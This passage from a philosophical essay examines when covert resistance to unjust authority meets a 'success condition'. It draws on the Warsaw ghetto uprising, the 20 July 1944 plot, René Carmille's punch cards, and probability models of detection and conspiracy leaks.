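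It is a good objection to blaming Gerstein for trying, but a weaker reply to the tribunal's other point, because he also arranged the deliveries he tried to sabotage. If his sabotage saved nobody, it could not outweigh whatever his work contributed to the killing. The best argument on his behalf is that he used what he learned in his position to alert the outside world, which was a different aim with its own chance of success. In 1965 the premier of Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Tübingen, formally rehabilitated him.

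### Small successes and better alternatives

The outcomes of the German and Swiss cases can be reconciled by looking at what partial success achieved in each. Grüninger's false dates and the doctors' deletions each protected particular people, and rescuing people one at a time is an aim that can be partly achieved. Gerstein could count the consignments of gas he spoiled, but nobody could connect a spoiled consignment with a survivor. The Tübingen tribunal objected that he had only a small effect on the means of killing and left the number of deaths the same. A court could hold that view and still accept a small number of rescues. Shayler's case is similar, because even if his articles had led to some reforms at MI5, he could not have linked those reforms to anyone's safety.

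The tribunals differed more over whether a resister must choose the most effective option. Woolf's rule that an act should be no more than is "reasonably necessary" limits the harm a defendant may do, but does not require the defendant to achieve as much as possible. An English court applying this rule would not condemn the clerk for saving eight families a year by leaving names off the list, even if the clerk could save twenty by joining an escape network. The German court required more, exempting only doctors who had tried to save as many patients as they could and had no other means. The Tübingen tribunal went furthest and expected Gerstein to exhaust every possibility.

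If the Tübingen standard applied to everyone, a shopkeeper who hid one fugitive in the cellar would be a wrongdoer for doing less than the maximum, since the shopkeeper could have hidden two or sold the shop to pay for forged passports. That would be absurd when the neighbours did nothing and faced no tribunal. Delmas's view that the duty to resist does not demand heroic self-sacrifice seems right here.

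The stricter standard is easier to defend for people whose resistance depends on doing part of the authority's work. The shopkeeper only has to show that hiding the fugitive was likely to do more good than harm. Gerstein and the doctors had to explain why they did not leave, and a small rescue or a spoiled delivery justified staying only if leaving, or refusing along with others, would have achieved less. Like them, the clerk needs more than proof that the omissions work. The clerk also needs some reason to think that the registry would deport at least as many people if the clerk resigned.

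## What counts as success, and resistance that has no hope of it

An act's chance of success depends on what counts as success. The Tübingen tribunal judged Kurt Gerstein's sabotage by the number of lives it saved, which was apparently none. He would have done better if it had asked whether he delayed a delivery or showed that one SS officer would not fully cooperate. But if resisters could choose any aim they liked, they would all meet the success condition, because every act achieves something.

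### Aims a resister might have

Suppose a train is due to leave on Monday with five hundred deportees, and a railway worker secretly damages the engine. The worker might have any of six aims:

- to stop the harm, by ending the deportations
- to reduce it, by giving some of the passengers a chance to escape
- to delay it, by holding the train until Thursday
- to deter later wrongs, by making officials reluctant to schedule more trains
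- to affirm the victims' worth, by showing that somebody objects to their treatment
- to keep the worker's own hands clean, by having no part in sending the train

Ending the deportations is an all-or-nothing aim, but helping passengers escape is divisible, because each escape is a separate success. If the authorities discover the sabotage later, that does not undo the escapes.

The success condition can rule out an act only if the act could fail to achieve its aim. Achieving the aim must also be worth the harm the act does. Otherwise, a saboteur could justify derailing a train by aiming only to make a loud noise.

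Stopping the harm and reducing it both pass the two tests easily. Delay passes if the extra time is worth something. Delaying a train to a camp by three days could save everyone on board if an advancing army is about to cut the line, but the delay is worth much less if the same people are sent there afterwards. Deterrence also passes the first test because it can fail, although it is hard to know whether it has worked.

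An act of resistance has expressive success when it achieves something by what it shows or affirms, such as the victims' worth, even if it does not stop the harm. Expressive success is hard to accept as an aim because the act seems to guarantee it. If damaging a train's engine is itself a way of objecting, a worker who damages it has objected whatever happens to the train.

Keeping one's hands clean is even easier, since the worker could resign. It is a poor justification for sabotage or deceit, because people can avoid taking part in a wrong without doing anything that would ordinarily be wrong. If the registry clerk cared only about clean hands, they would openly refuse to draw up the deportation list.

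### Defence that cannot work

In the summer of 1942 the Germans deported more than 250,000 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto to the Treblinka extermination camp. On 19 April 1943 several hundred poorly armed Jewish fighters attacked the troops who came to deport the remaining inhabitants. Parts of the ghetto held out for nearly a month while the Germans burned it block by block and killed or deported almost everyone they found.

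In 2008, the philosopher Daniel Statman used the uprising to challenge the success condition. In passages quoted in *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth 2022), Statman says that the fighters knew they were almost certain to die and were fighting for their honour, or for "three lines in history", as one leader of the Jewish resistance put it. If success means saving lives, the condition seems to imply that the fighters had no right to kill German soldiers in self-defence, which Statman found shocking.

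Helen Frowe's case has one attacker and one victim. Eric is raping Fran, who is not strong enough to stop him. She can break his wrist, but this will not end the attack. Most people think she may break it anyway. The puzzle is that the following claims cannot all be true:

1. People may harm an attacker in self-defence only if doing so has a reasonable chance of averting the threat.
2. Fran has no chance of averting the threat by breaking Eric's wrist.
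3. Fran acts in self-defence, and may break his wrist.

Requiring a lower chance of success when the harm is greater does not solve this, because an act with no chance of averting a harm has an expected benefit of zero, however great the harm.

Real victims can seldom be sure that they have no chance of success. In January 1943 Jewish fighters in Warsaw resisted a deportation, and the Germans broke it off after a few days. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, doubts that anyone would tell a victim to hold back if resistance had even a 1 per cent chance of averting some future harm. To rule out any such chance, he imagines a victim who can only scratch her killer's arm, and who knows that the scratch will neither slow him down nor protect anyone else later. He thinks nearly everyone would still allow her to scratch him.

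Husak also points out that calling resistance "futile" can mean either that it averts no harm or that it is wholly pointless. The scratch averts no harm, but it may still have a point.

### Statman's honour solution

Statman's answer is that hopeless resisters are defending something they can still protect. The argument, which Flanigan (2023), in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, also sets out, goes roughly like this:

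1. An attacker threatens a victim's body or life, and also threatens the victim's honour by treating the victim as a mere object.
2. Honour depends partly on how other people see us, so an attacker can damage it.
3. Victims may use force to defend their honour as well as their bodies.
4. Resistance tells the attacker, the victim and any audience that the victim is not a passive object, and so protects the victim's honour even if it fails to stop the attack.
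5. Hopeless resistance therefore has a good chance of achieving a legitimate defensive aim, and meets the success condition.

Statman prefers "honour" to "dignity" because people generally think that nobody can lose their dignity, and it would be odd to use force to protect something that cannot be lost.

The third premise needs a limit, because an insult also threatens honour but does not justify breaking the speaker's wrist. Statman treats honour as a fairly minor interest, but he thinks that when a victim cannot stop a physical attack, the seriousness of that attack determines how much force the victim may use. Frowe, who prefers to speak of moral standing, thinks the threat to moral standing grows with the physical threat but is less serious than the physical threat itself. On her view, Fran may break Eric's wrist, but only while the attack continues.

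### Whether honour justifies the harm

If fighting back is enough to protect honour, nobody who fights back can fail. The political theorist Kuo objects that the honour solution therefore almost abolishes the success condition and "solves the problem by removing the problem". Flanigan mentions a possible exception for resistance so pathetic that it makes the victim look worse. But a success condition that excluded only embarrassing attempts would rule out very little resistance.

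However, an aim can be easy to achieve and still justify only a small amount of harm. On the sliding scale, resistance in defence of honour has a chance of success close to 1, but its only benefit is affirming honour. That benefit could justify breaking a culpable attacker's wrist, but it would not justify burning down an occupied block of flats.

Statman cannot keep the permissible harm this low, because he bases the limit on the physical attack. He counts resistance as successful if it protects honour, which it is almost certain to do, but he sets the permissible harm by the higher stakes of saving a life. Kenneth Ward's pipeline case has the same mismatch.

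In *Necessity and Liability*, Bowen (2016) argues that the honour view cannot justify serious harm. In his main case, a victim can either retreat safely from a would-be killer and call the police, or stand her ground and kill him. If the physical threat sets the limit on defensive harm, she could apparently kill him to defend her honour, even though she doesn't need to kill him to save her life. Bowen thinks defending honour could justify breaking the attacker's leg at most. If someone would give up a month of life to avoid a broken leg, then killing the attacker wrongs him about as much as killing him a month later would.

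Bowen also challenges Frowe's claim that the victim may defend her honour only during the attack. If the threat to honour depends on the physical attack, then by the time Fran can break Eric's wrist, he has already violated her honour and she can only restore it. But if restoring honour justifies breaking his wrist, it also justifies doing so when she finds him in a bar the next day, which looks more like revenge than defence.

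Bowen's last question is why affirming honour requires harming anyone. People usually express condemnation in words, and Gandhi's followers stayed peaceful when the authorities beat them during the Salt March of 1930. Bowen thinks that if violence is only the conventional way to defend one's honour, we should change the convention.

Flanigan finds another problem in Frowe's version, which appears to count the threat to moral standing on top of the physical threat. Suppose killing an attacker is proportionate only if the attack reaches 100 units of seriousness. A beating of 75 units would not be enough by itself. But if the threat to the victim's moral standing is 40 per cent as serious as the beating, it adds 30 units, and the total of 105 would permit the victim to kill. Flanigan thinks few people judge ordinary assaults this way.

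### People who do not resist

Hereth objects that the honour solution fails whether or not Fran would lose her honour by not resisting. If she would lose it, the solution is an insult to every rape victim who did not or could not fight back, and to every Jew in Warsaw who went to the trains without a struggle, because it implies that they had a reason to be ashamed. Hereth denies that any of them did. If Fran would keep her honour, she does not need to break Eric's wrist to protect it, so the harm is unnecessary.

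Hereth considers whether honour might instead mean receiving proper treatment. That does not help, because breaking Eric's wrist will not make him treat Fran properly. If it did, he would stop raping her, and her resistance would not be futile. Decent third parties, for their part, would respect her whether or not she fought.

In *Feminism, Honor and Self-Defense* (2023), Statman rejected the criticism and maintained that victims who resist violently partly defend themselves because they protect their honour. One way to support him is to separate damage from disgrace. A lie printed in a newspaper can damage someone's reputation even though they have done nothing shameful. Replying may limit the damage, but nobody should blame a victim who stays silent.

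This answer avoids the insult, but it makes the value of resistance depend on someone noticing it. A reply to a newspaper does nothing for a person's reputation if nobody reads it. The Germans and people on the other side of the wall could see the ghetto fighters' resistance, an advantage that someone who resists in secret does not have.

### The attacker's guilt

Other philosophers appeal to what the attacker has done. Øverland (2011), in *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain*, argues that culpable aggressors have a weaker claim to protection from harm. If Eric's guilt weakens his claim, Fran can break his wrist without having to show that it will protect her. This argument requires no claim about the honour of victims who do not resist.

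Benbaji and Statman (2021), in *Against Moral Taint*, object that this approach has unacceptable consequences and still fails to explain futile self-defence. They prefer to look for a threatened interest of the victim's, and think honour is the best candidate. Some of Øverland's own conclusions show why the approach is controversial. He thinks a culpable attacker's claim to protection remains reduced even after the attacker is incapacitated and harmless, and suggests that it might be permissible to save one's pet instead.

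A person's guilt is also not a reason to harm them. Flanigan notes that harming someone may need a justification even if they have no right against being harmed. Arneson (2018), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, gives guilt a large role, and thinks a victim may kill many villainous attackers to save one innocent life. But he thinks guilt makes someone a permissible target only if attacking them is necessary to reduce an unjust threat.

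An official's guilt could still justify some deception. An official who enforces a murderous policy has little claim to the truth, so the clerk would not wrong that official by handing in a false list. But the official's guilt does not excuse a saboteur for endangering a train driver who knows nothing about the passengers. Øverland accepts that success matters more in war than in private self-defence because war usually kills innocent people. For the same reason, success matters more when sabotage puts bystanders at risk.

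### Resistance as protest

Flanigan thinks Fran is protesting rather than defending herself. Ferzan (2018), in *Defending Honor and Beyond*, similarly concludes that what Frowe calls defending honour is valuable as expression and not as defence. On Flanigan's account, victims are saying no to the wrong, and very serious wrongs may require something more forceful than words. The protest must be proportionate to the wrong, directed at those responsible and strong enough to express how serious it is.

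Flanigan's example is Frederick Douglass, who was enslaved in Maryland and in 1834 fought back against Edward Covey, a farmer known for breaking the will of enslaved people. Douglass told Covey that he meant to resist "come what might". Covey gave up and never beat him again, but Flanigan thinks Douglass would have been justified even if Covey had won.

This answers Bowen's question about why words may not be enough, although people will disagree about how much force a protest needs. It also avoids Kuo's objection, because on this view success does not justify the act. The success condition would then apply to acts of defence, and protest would have its own conditions. But protest cannot justify much harm to people who are not responsible for the wrong, since Flanigan requires resisters to direct it at those who are.

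### Belgium in 1914

Deterrence is a more practical aim for hopeless resistance. On 2 August 1914 Germany demanded that Belgium let German troops through to France. The Belgian chief of staff told the king's council that the army could not stop the Germans, but the government refused the demand. By McInerney's figures, Belgian resistance delayed the Germans by only two days, and 5,000 civilians were killed or injured in August alone. More than a million Belgians fled abroad. Yet most writers on the ethics of war think that Belgium was entitled to fight.

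McInerney argues that Belgium could have met the success condition if its leaders reasonably believed that resistance would protect other people later. A lost war can protect them in three ways. It can destroy weapons and kill soldiers that the aggressor would need for its next invasion. It can show that small states will inflict losses on invaders. It can also strengthen the rule that states must respect one another's borders and independence, so that fewer governments consider invading.

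The second of these works through reputation. Two drivers playing Chicken head straight towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver known to be willing to crash has an advantage, even in a smaller car. McInerney cites the Falklands War as a case where a state failed to show such determination. Britain did not respond firmly to Argentina's early probes in the South Atlantic, and President Galtieri later said he had thought a British military response improbable.

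The evidence that Belgium deterred anyone is weak. Germany continued into France and invaded Belgium again in 1940. McInerney concedes both points and replies that we cannot count the wars that deterrence prevented. That is true, but it also means a government can claim a deterrent effect for almost any lost war. He also relies on statements by Belgian leaders about their duty to Europe. The statements show that the leaders were thinking of other countries, but not that they had good reason to expect to deter anyone.

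Belgium had a better practical argument for resisting in 1914. Britain had promised to protect Belgian neutrality, and it declared war on Germany on 4 August, after the invasion began. If the Belgians had let the German army through, the British government would have found it harder to persuade its public to fight. The Belgians could reasonably have hoped to gain an ally by refusing, even though their own army could not win.

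McInerney's argument applies only if the aggressor is likely to act again, other potential aggressors are watching, and the resistance inflicts enough losses to make an impression. These limits matter for resistance inside a country, and he doubts that civil wars have the same deterrent effect. Like Lang, he gives weight to the population's informed support.

### Acts that nobody sees

An undiscovered act cannot deter anyone by showing a will to resist. As long as the clerk's omissions work, the deportation office thinks its list is complete and its staff are obedient. The clerk depends on the office assuming that people who do not visibly resist are loyal, an assumption that *Exit, Voice, Loyalty, or Deliberate Obstruction*, a study of everyday resistance under oppression, warns against.

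Covert acts can still deter without being recognized as resistance, because they can reduce what the authority can do. A mechanic who secretly ruins every truck in the depot may prevent next month's deportation as well as tomorrow's, even if the office blames bad maintenance.

Resisters who hide only their identity can still communicate. Between 1940 and 1942, Otto and Elise Hampel, a working-class couple in Berlin, left more than 200 handwritten cards and leaflets in public places, urging people not to cooperate with the Nazi regime. Most readers promptly handed them to the police, so the Hampels had little chance of starting a revolt, but they reliably told the authorities that somebody in Berlin objected. The regime executed the couple in April 1943.

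The clerk does not even have the police as an audience. Flanigan thinks a protest can be worthwhile if the wrongdoer refuses to listen, but asks what the point would be if the wrongdoer could not hear it. "Shouting into the void" may relieve someone's feelings, but he does not count it as fitting protest. He also thinks that rejecting the wrong inwardly is not enough, just as feeling grateful is not the same as thanking someone.

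Resistance can support a person's self-respect even if no one else knows about it. In *Quiet Resistance*, Tamara Fakhoury defends resistance done for reasons of love, which is valuable largely because it lets people maintain respect for their own values under oppression. Bernard Boxill, whom Flanigan discusses, argues that protest gives people evidence of their own self-respect. A clerk who spends all day preparing deportations might want such evidence, and a secret omission could provide it.

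But self-respect is a poor justification for anything that harms other people. Hereth cites Carol Hay's view that when an oppressed person can do nothing else, recognising that something is wrong can be a form of resistance. If recognition is enough to keep one's self-respect, sabotage is unnecessary for that purpose. Suppose the evening check restores every name the clerk leaves off. The clerk may reasonably go on leaving names off if this harms nobody. But if the office responds to each missing name by adding another family, the clerk would be exposing that family to harm to protect their own self-respect.

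Secret resisters can also address people who will learn about the act later. In the Warsaw ghetto, the historian Emanuel Ringelblum organised a group of about 60 people who secretly collected diaries, official notices, essays and testimony. The group passed reports to the Polish underground, which sent them to London. It buried the collection in metal boxes and milk cans. Only three members survived the war. One of them helped searchers find the first part of the collection in 1946, and builders found the second in 1950, but nobody has found the third.

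Preserving a hidden record is a better candidate than self-respect for what counts as success, because it can fail. The boxes might have flooded, or everyone who knew where they were might have died. The effort can also partly succeed, since each surviving document is useful without the others. The clerk could pursue this aim by keeping a true copy of every list, which might later help families trace their relatives or courts convict the organisers. That would require no sabotage or false entries, so the aim can justify hiding papers from the authority but not much more.

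### The plot of 20 July 1944

Henning von Tresckow, a German staff officer on the Eastern Front, wanted a secret plot to kill Hitler to have a public meaning even if it failed. On 13 March 1943, as Hitler was leaving the front, Tresckow asked an officer on Hitler's plane to carry a parcel that supposedly contained two bottles of liqueur. It contained a bomb, which did not explode. The next day Tresckow's aide, Fabian von Schlabrendorff, flew to Hitler's headquarters and exchanged the parcel for real bottles. On 21 March another officer, Rudolf-Christoph von Gersdorff, took explosives to an exhibition in Berlin, intending to kill Hitler and himself, but Hitler left after a few minutes.

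That year Tresckow worked with Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg to turn an official emergency plan, Operation Valkyrie, into a plan for a coup. The government had designed the original to let the Reserve Army, troops stationed at home, suppress unrest. In the plotters' version, the army would announce that Hitler was dead and that a group of Nazi officials was trying to seize power. Soldiers who knew nothing of the plot would then arrest the party's leaders, believing they were protecting the state.

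After the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, Stauffenberg asked Tresckow whether there was still any point in going ahead. According to Schlabrendorff's later account, Tresckow replied that they must attempt the assassination at any cost, and must act in Berlin even if it failed. He said the practical purpose no longer mattered, only that the German resistance had dared to take the decisive step before the world and history.

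Stauffenberg had become chief of staff of the Reserve Army, which gave him access to Hitler's briefings. On 20 July he took two packages of explosives to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. He had lost a hand and two fingers of the other in the war, and an interruption left him time to prime only one package. He put the briefcase under the map table and left the room. Another officer apparently moved it behind a heavy table support. The explosion killed three officers and a stenographer, but Hitler escaped with minor injuries.

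Stauffenberg flew back to Berlin convinced that Hitler was dead. His fellow plotters had received conflicting reports and waited about three hours before issuing most of the Valkyrie orders. Major Otto Ernst Remer, who was not part of the plot, followed the orders and surrounded the government district. Then Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, put him on the telephone with Hitler, and Remer turned his troops against the coup. In Paris, the army arrested more than a thousand members of the SS and security police but released them that night.

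Shortly after midnight the commander of the Reserve Army, General Friedrich Fromm, had Stauffenberg and three others shot. Tresckow killed himself at the front on 21 July, staging his death as a partisan attack to protect his friends. The police arrested hundreds of people, including relatives of the plotters, and put some of the plotters' children in a home under different surnames. The People's Court held show trials before film cameras, and the regime hanged many of the defendants. About 200 people died over the plot. Hitler gave command of the Reserve Army to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. In August the police also arrested several thousand former politicians and trade unionists, most of whom had played no part in the plot.

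The plot failed in its practical aim, which, unlike the clerk's, could not be partly achieved. Hitler was injured but remained in power. The coup also depended on soldiers believing he was dead, so his survival ruined the deception as well as the assassination.

Tresckow's other aim depended on the plot becoming public, and at first the publicity did not help. Hitler told the nation on the radio that the plotters were a tiny clique of ambitious officers. In August Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that Germany's leaders were murdering one another, or trying to. Opinion changed slowly after the war. In 1952 a West German court convicted Remer, by then a far-right politician, of defaming the plotters by calling them traitors. The German government now honours them every year in the courtyard where Stauffenberg died.

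Tresckow had planned the failed bomb of March 1943 for much the same reasons, but it expressed nothing to the world at the time because only a few conspirators knew about it. Even his message to Stauffenberg might have been lost if Schlabrendorff had not survived to publish his recollections. Schlabrendorff was facing trial when an American air raid killed the court's president in February 1945, and the court acquitted him the following month. Expressive success can therefore fail when the act is secret, because somebody has to discover it or live to describe it.

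That removes Kuo's objection in this case, but it does not show that the message was worth the deaths. The officers in the briefing room were helping to direct an unjust war, so a defender of the plot could argue that they had a weaker claim to protection. That argument is much harder to make about the stenographer. Not everyone who suffered in the reprisals had chosen to take part, either.

Tresckow had a stronger argument than the one he gave Stauffenberg. The regime was still murdering Jews, and about half of Germany's military deaths in the war came after 20 July 1944. If the coup had even a modest chance of ending the war early, the possible benefit was enormous. If the plotters had known that it had no chance, they would have needed to explain why sending their message required a bomb that could kill bystanders, such as the stenographer in the room.

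## How the risk of detection lowers the chance of success

The plot of 20 July 1944 could have failed in two ways. The police could have discovered it before Stauffenberg reached the briefing room, or his bomb could go off and leave Hitler alive, as it did. Every covert act faces both dangers, so its chance of success is the product of two factors:

*chance of success = chance of staying hidden long enough × chance that the act averts the harm if it stays hidden*

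Suppose a forged release order has a 90 per cent chance of fooling the guard, and a prisoner who gets past the guard has a 50 per cent chance of reaching safety. The forgery then has a 45 per cent chance of saving the prisoner (0.9 × 0.5). A forger who ignores the risk that the guard will detect the forgery will overestimate the chance of success.

How long the resistance must stay secret depends on its aim. The mechanic who disables the deportation trucks needs secrecy for one night, while the registry clerk who leaves families off the list needs it month after month. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) sets out the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need only temporary and imperfect secrecy, so later exposure does not show that they failed. For example, the clerk's omissions stay in place if a supervisor hears a rumour about the clerk but does not believe it.

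### How a small monthly risk accumulates

A detection risk of 5 per cent could be small or large, depending on the period it covers. Let *d* be the chance that the authority discovers the act in a given month, if it has not done so already. The chance that the act stays undetected is 1 − *d* for one month and (1 − *d*)ⁿ for *n* months.

If the clerk has a 5 per cent risk of being discovered each month, the chance of remaining undiscovered is 95 per cent after one month, 54 per cent after a year and 29 per cent after two years (0.95²⁴). By the end of the fourteenth month, the clerk is more likely than not to have been discovered.

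Suppose the clerk expects the deportations to go on for two years and considers a more ambitious plan. Instead of leaving families off the list, the clerk could corrupt the register itself, a few entries at a time, until nobody could use it to find anyone. This would take all 24 months, and if the office noticed before then, it would restore the entries from old copies. Even if the plan went undetected, the office might get addresses from somewhere else, so the clerk puts the chance that a ruined register would stop the deportations at 60 per cent. The chance of going undetected for 24 months is 29 per cent, so the plan's overall chance of success is about 18 per cent (0.29 × 0.6), compared with 60 per cent if there were no risk of detection. Whether 18 per cent is enough depends on the stakes and on who else is in danger.

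The formula assumes that the risk of detection is the same every month. In practice it might rise as the errors pile up, or change when a new supervisor arrives. In that case, the overall chance of staying hidden is the product of each month's chance.

The chance of success also rises the longer the clerk goes undetected. After the first year, with only 12 months left, it is about 32 per cent. Continuing a plan might therefore be justified even if its chance of success was too low to justify starting it. This does not justify the decision to start, because the clerk could not have counted on a lucky first year.

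### Aims that survive exposure

Ruining the register is all-or-nothing, since a half-corrupted register that the office can repair protects nobody, but leaving families off the list can succeed in part. Suppose the clerk leaves off one family a month, the chance of discovery is 5% each month, and each omission saves the family if that month passes without discovery. Over two years, the clerk can expect to save 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95²⁴ families, or about 13.

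Under either plan, the clerk has a 71 per cent chance of being discovered within two years. But if discovery came in the twentieth month, the first plan would have achieved nothing, while the second would already have saved 19 families. The table shows how both plans depend on the monthly risk.

| Monthly detection risk | Chance of staying hidden for 24 months | Chance that ruining the register succeeds | Families saved on average by omissions |
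|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 47% | 21 |
| 2% | 62% | 37% | 19 |
| 5% | 29% | 18% | 13 |
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 8 |

The clerk saves 13 families on average, but the number can vary widely. At a monthly risk of 5 per cent, the clerk has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one family, a 77 per cent chance of saving at least five and a 29 per cent chance of saving all 24. The chance of success for a divisible aim therefore depends on how much of it must be achieved. The fairest way to apply the success condition is to compare the expected number of rescues with the harm the clerk's omissions might lead to, including any harm the authority does after discovering them.

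Detection can undo some rescues. If an inspector uses the old lists to identify the missing families while they are still at home, the police can collect them. The clerk's aim is then all-or-nothing, even though it looked divisible. The clerk has a 71 per cent chance of saving nobody and a 29 per cent chance of saving 24 families, or seven on average.

A rescue usually becomes permanent because of a later event, such as the family's escape abroad. If each family on the clerk's list needed three more months of secrecy to get out of reach, the average number of families saved would fall only from 13.5 to 11.5, because exposure would endanger only the most recently rescued families.

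If the families cannot leave, each new omission endangers those already saved. Suppose 19 families are safe as long as nobody looks into the lists, and nobody would do so if the clerk stopped now. One more omission has a 95 per cent chance of bringing the total to 20 and a 5 per cent chance of reducing it to zero. The average outcome is still 19, so the clerk would gain nothing by continuing. After that, each omission would on average lose more families than it saved. There is a case for stopping sooner, because the families already saved would bear the risk and the clerk cannot ask them whether they accept it.

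An all-or-nothing aim can sometimes be the better choice. If the clerk could ruin the register in two months instead of 24, he or she would have a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden and a 54 per cent chance of success. Such a plan might save hundreds of families, whereas the omissions would save 13.

### The number of people in the secret

Other people who know about a covert act may reveal it, on purpose or by accident. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modeled this risk mathematically to test conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings. He assumed that the conspirators are generally committed to secrecy and that a leak from any one of them exposes the whole conspiracy. He left out the possibility that outsiders would discover it independently.

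The model resembles the clerk's formula, with people in place of months. Let *r* be the chance that a given member leaks the secret in a year. Ross explains in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that the chance of everyone keeping quiet for the year is (1 − *r*)² for two people and (1 − *r*)ᴺ for *N* people. The chance of a leak in a year is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ. Grimes treated this chance as the expected number of leaks per year, *φ*, which makes the chance of exposure within *t* years 1 − *e*^(−*φt*), where *e* is about 2.718.

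Even when each member of a network is reliable, the risk of a leak becomes serious as the network grows. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given month, a person acting alone has a 79 per cent chance of getting through two years without a leak, while a network of twelve has a 6 per cent chance.

Grimes estimated *r* from three secrets that came out:

- The US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users, which Snowden revealed after about six years. Grimes counted all of the agency's 30,000 staff.
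- The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis. Grimes assumed 6,700 people and 25 years.
- The FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence, for which he assumed 500 people and six years.

He supposed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and used this to work out the yearly risk that any one person would leak it. This risk was about four in a million in the first two cases and 60 times higher in the FBI case. Using the lowest estimate, he calculated that a secret can involve about 2,500 people for five years, or 1,257 for ten, before the chance of a leak exceeds 5 per cent. With the FBI figure, the five-year limit drops to about 42 people.

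Critics quickly found a mathematical error in Grimes's paper. For groups that shrink as members die, the original graphs showed the total probability of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's post, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published five weeks after the paper, gave a new formula. The error did not affect the results for groups of constant size.

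The estimates of *r* are a bigger problem. Hagen points out that Grimes used only conspiracies that came to light, and nobody can count those that stayed secret. This would make the estimates too high. But Grimes also counted an agency's entire staff as conspirators, which makes them too low. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the surveillance programme may have involved only hundreds of people, or even tens. If 300 people knew about it, the estimate would be 100 times higher. There is no way to tell which error is larger.

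Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, who notes that none of the three whistleblowers belonged to the conspiracy he exposed. The FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst, for example, revealed misconduct he had taken no part in. Hagen replies that all three still worked inside the institutions concerned, but agrees that the size of an institution is a poor guide to how many people could discover a particular secret. The clerk may likewise be in more danger from a colleague at the next desk, whom the clerk has told nothing, than from an accomplice.

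Grimes's figures are almost no use for estimating a resistance network's chances. His examples include no groups of ten or twenty people, as Robbins notes, and Ross argues that reasoning of this kind cannot rule out small conspiracies that have no need to recruit. Members of a resistance network may be much more committed than an agency's staff, but the police may also torture them. One leak does not always expose everything, since a courier may know only one other member. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) answers a similar objection by arguing that scientists check one another's findings, so a fraud would need the whole field's cooperation, but this reply does not apply to resistance networks.

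The model's general shape is more useful than its numbers. It implies that helpers must improve a plan considerably to be worth the added risk. Suppose the clerk recruits three people to help ruin the register, each with a 1 per cent chance of leaking in any month. The chance of staying hidden for two years then falls from 29 per cent to 14 per cent. Even if their help made the plan certain to work once completed, its chance of success would be 14 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the clerk alone.

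### René Carmille's punch cards

René Carmille was a French army comptroller who had worked in military intelligence. After France's defeat in 1940, he set up and ran a national statistical service for the Vichy regime, which collaborated with Germany. The service recorded information about the population on punch cards, which machines could sort.

*Justice pour René Carmille* (Lévy, 2020), a sympathetic account, describes two secret aims, one of which was to prepare a new French army. Carmille's staff put the records of 2.5 million demobilised soldiers on cards and used an occupational census to update their addresses. By the summer of 1942 they had finished preparing to mobilise 250,000 men.

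The other aim was to keep the machines from being used to persecute Jews. Carmille let the census include a question asking whether people were "of the Jewish race", and he promised Vichy's commissioner for Jewish affairs that he would process the forms from a separate compulsory registration of Jews. According to Lévy, this cooperation was a decoy. About 110,000 forms went to two regional offices, where Carmille gave staff spoken instructions to delay the work. By early 1944 the offices had produced only an unfinished table of anonymous totals.

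The mobilisation plan was close to all-or-nothing, because scattered soldiers are of little use until somebody can call them up together. In December 1940 a newspaper revealed that the main purpose of Carmille's service was to build a disguised recruitment file, but the work continued. When German troops occupied southern France in November 1942, Carmille tried to persuade Marshal Pétain, the head of the Vichy state, to assemble several divisions against them. When that failed, he had the mobilisation files destroyed. The plan failed because he could not call up the soldiers when the time came. His cards helped to mobilise an army quickly only in Algeria, which the Allies had by then reached, and that army segregated its Jewish soldiers.

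The delay could succeed in part, because Carmille's eventual arrest could not give the authorities back the months they had already lost. His service also supplied false identity cards to Jews, resisters and German deserters, and each card could protect its holder even if the others failed.

How much harm the delay prevented is much less certain. The Paris police organised the mass arrests of July 1942 mainly from their own card file, and delaying one set of records achieves little if the police can use another. Some of the delay would probably have happened anyway, because many of those registered had been born abroad or in German-annexed Alsace and had no identity number. Little evidence supports popular accounts that credit Carmille with saving tens of thousands of Jews. Touchelay (2010), in *La Société de statistique de Paris et les fondations de l'expertise*, describes the surviving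 archives on the origins of the statistical service as meagre, especially for the Occupation.

The Gestapo found Carmille through his membership in Marco Polo, a resistance network in Lyon, and not through the delay. In November 1943 an explosion destroyed a truck that the city's German headquarters used as a telephone exchange, and the Gestapo began tracing the network's members. Somebody warned Carmille, but he stayed at his post. The Gestapo arrested him in early February 1944 and tortured him, and he died in Dachau in January 1945. If Carmille had estimated only the risk that somebody would notice the delay, he would have underestimated the danger, because exposure in one activity can end all of a person's others.

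### Judging one's own chances

The clerk has to estimate the monthly risk without help, because people who don't know about the plan cannot point out mistakes in it. Lee, in *Bok*, quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok's definition of keeping a secret from someone as intentionally blocking information about it, or evidence of it, from reaching that person. Bok did not regard secrecy as wrong in itself, and Lee also quotes her view that some control over it is indispensable for planning and acting. But she warned in *Secrets* that secrecy can damage the judgement of those who practise it, because it shuts out criticism.

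Asking for a second opinion raises the risk of detection. If the clerk consults a friend who has a 1 per cent chance of letting the secret slip in any month, the chance of staying hidden for two years falls from 29 per cent to 23 per cent. Knowing the secret may also put the friend in danger.

A clerk who decides alone will probably be too optimistic. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein reported that American students tended to think misfortunes were less likely to happen to them than to their classmates. In his 2021 article, Grimes mentions research in which the opponents of vaccination who claimed to know the most about vaccines and autism knew the least. Neither finding concerns people who resist a dangerous authority, and fear might make some of them overestimate the risk instead.

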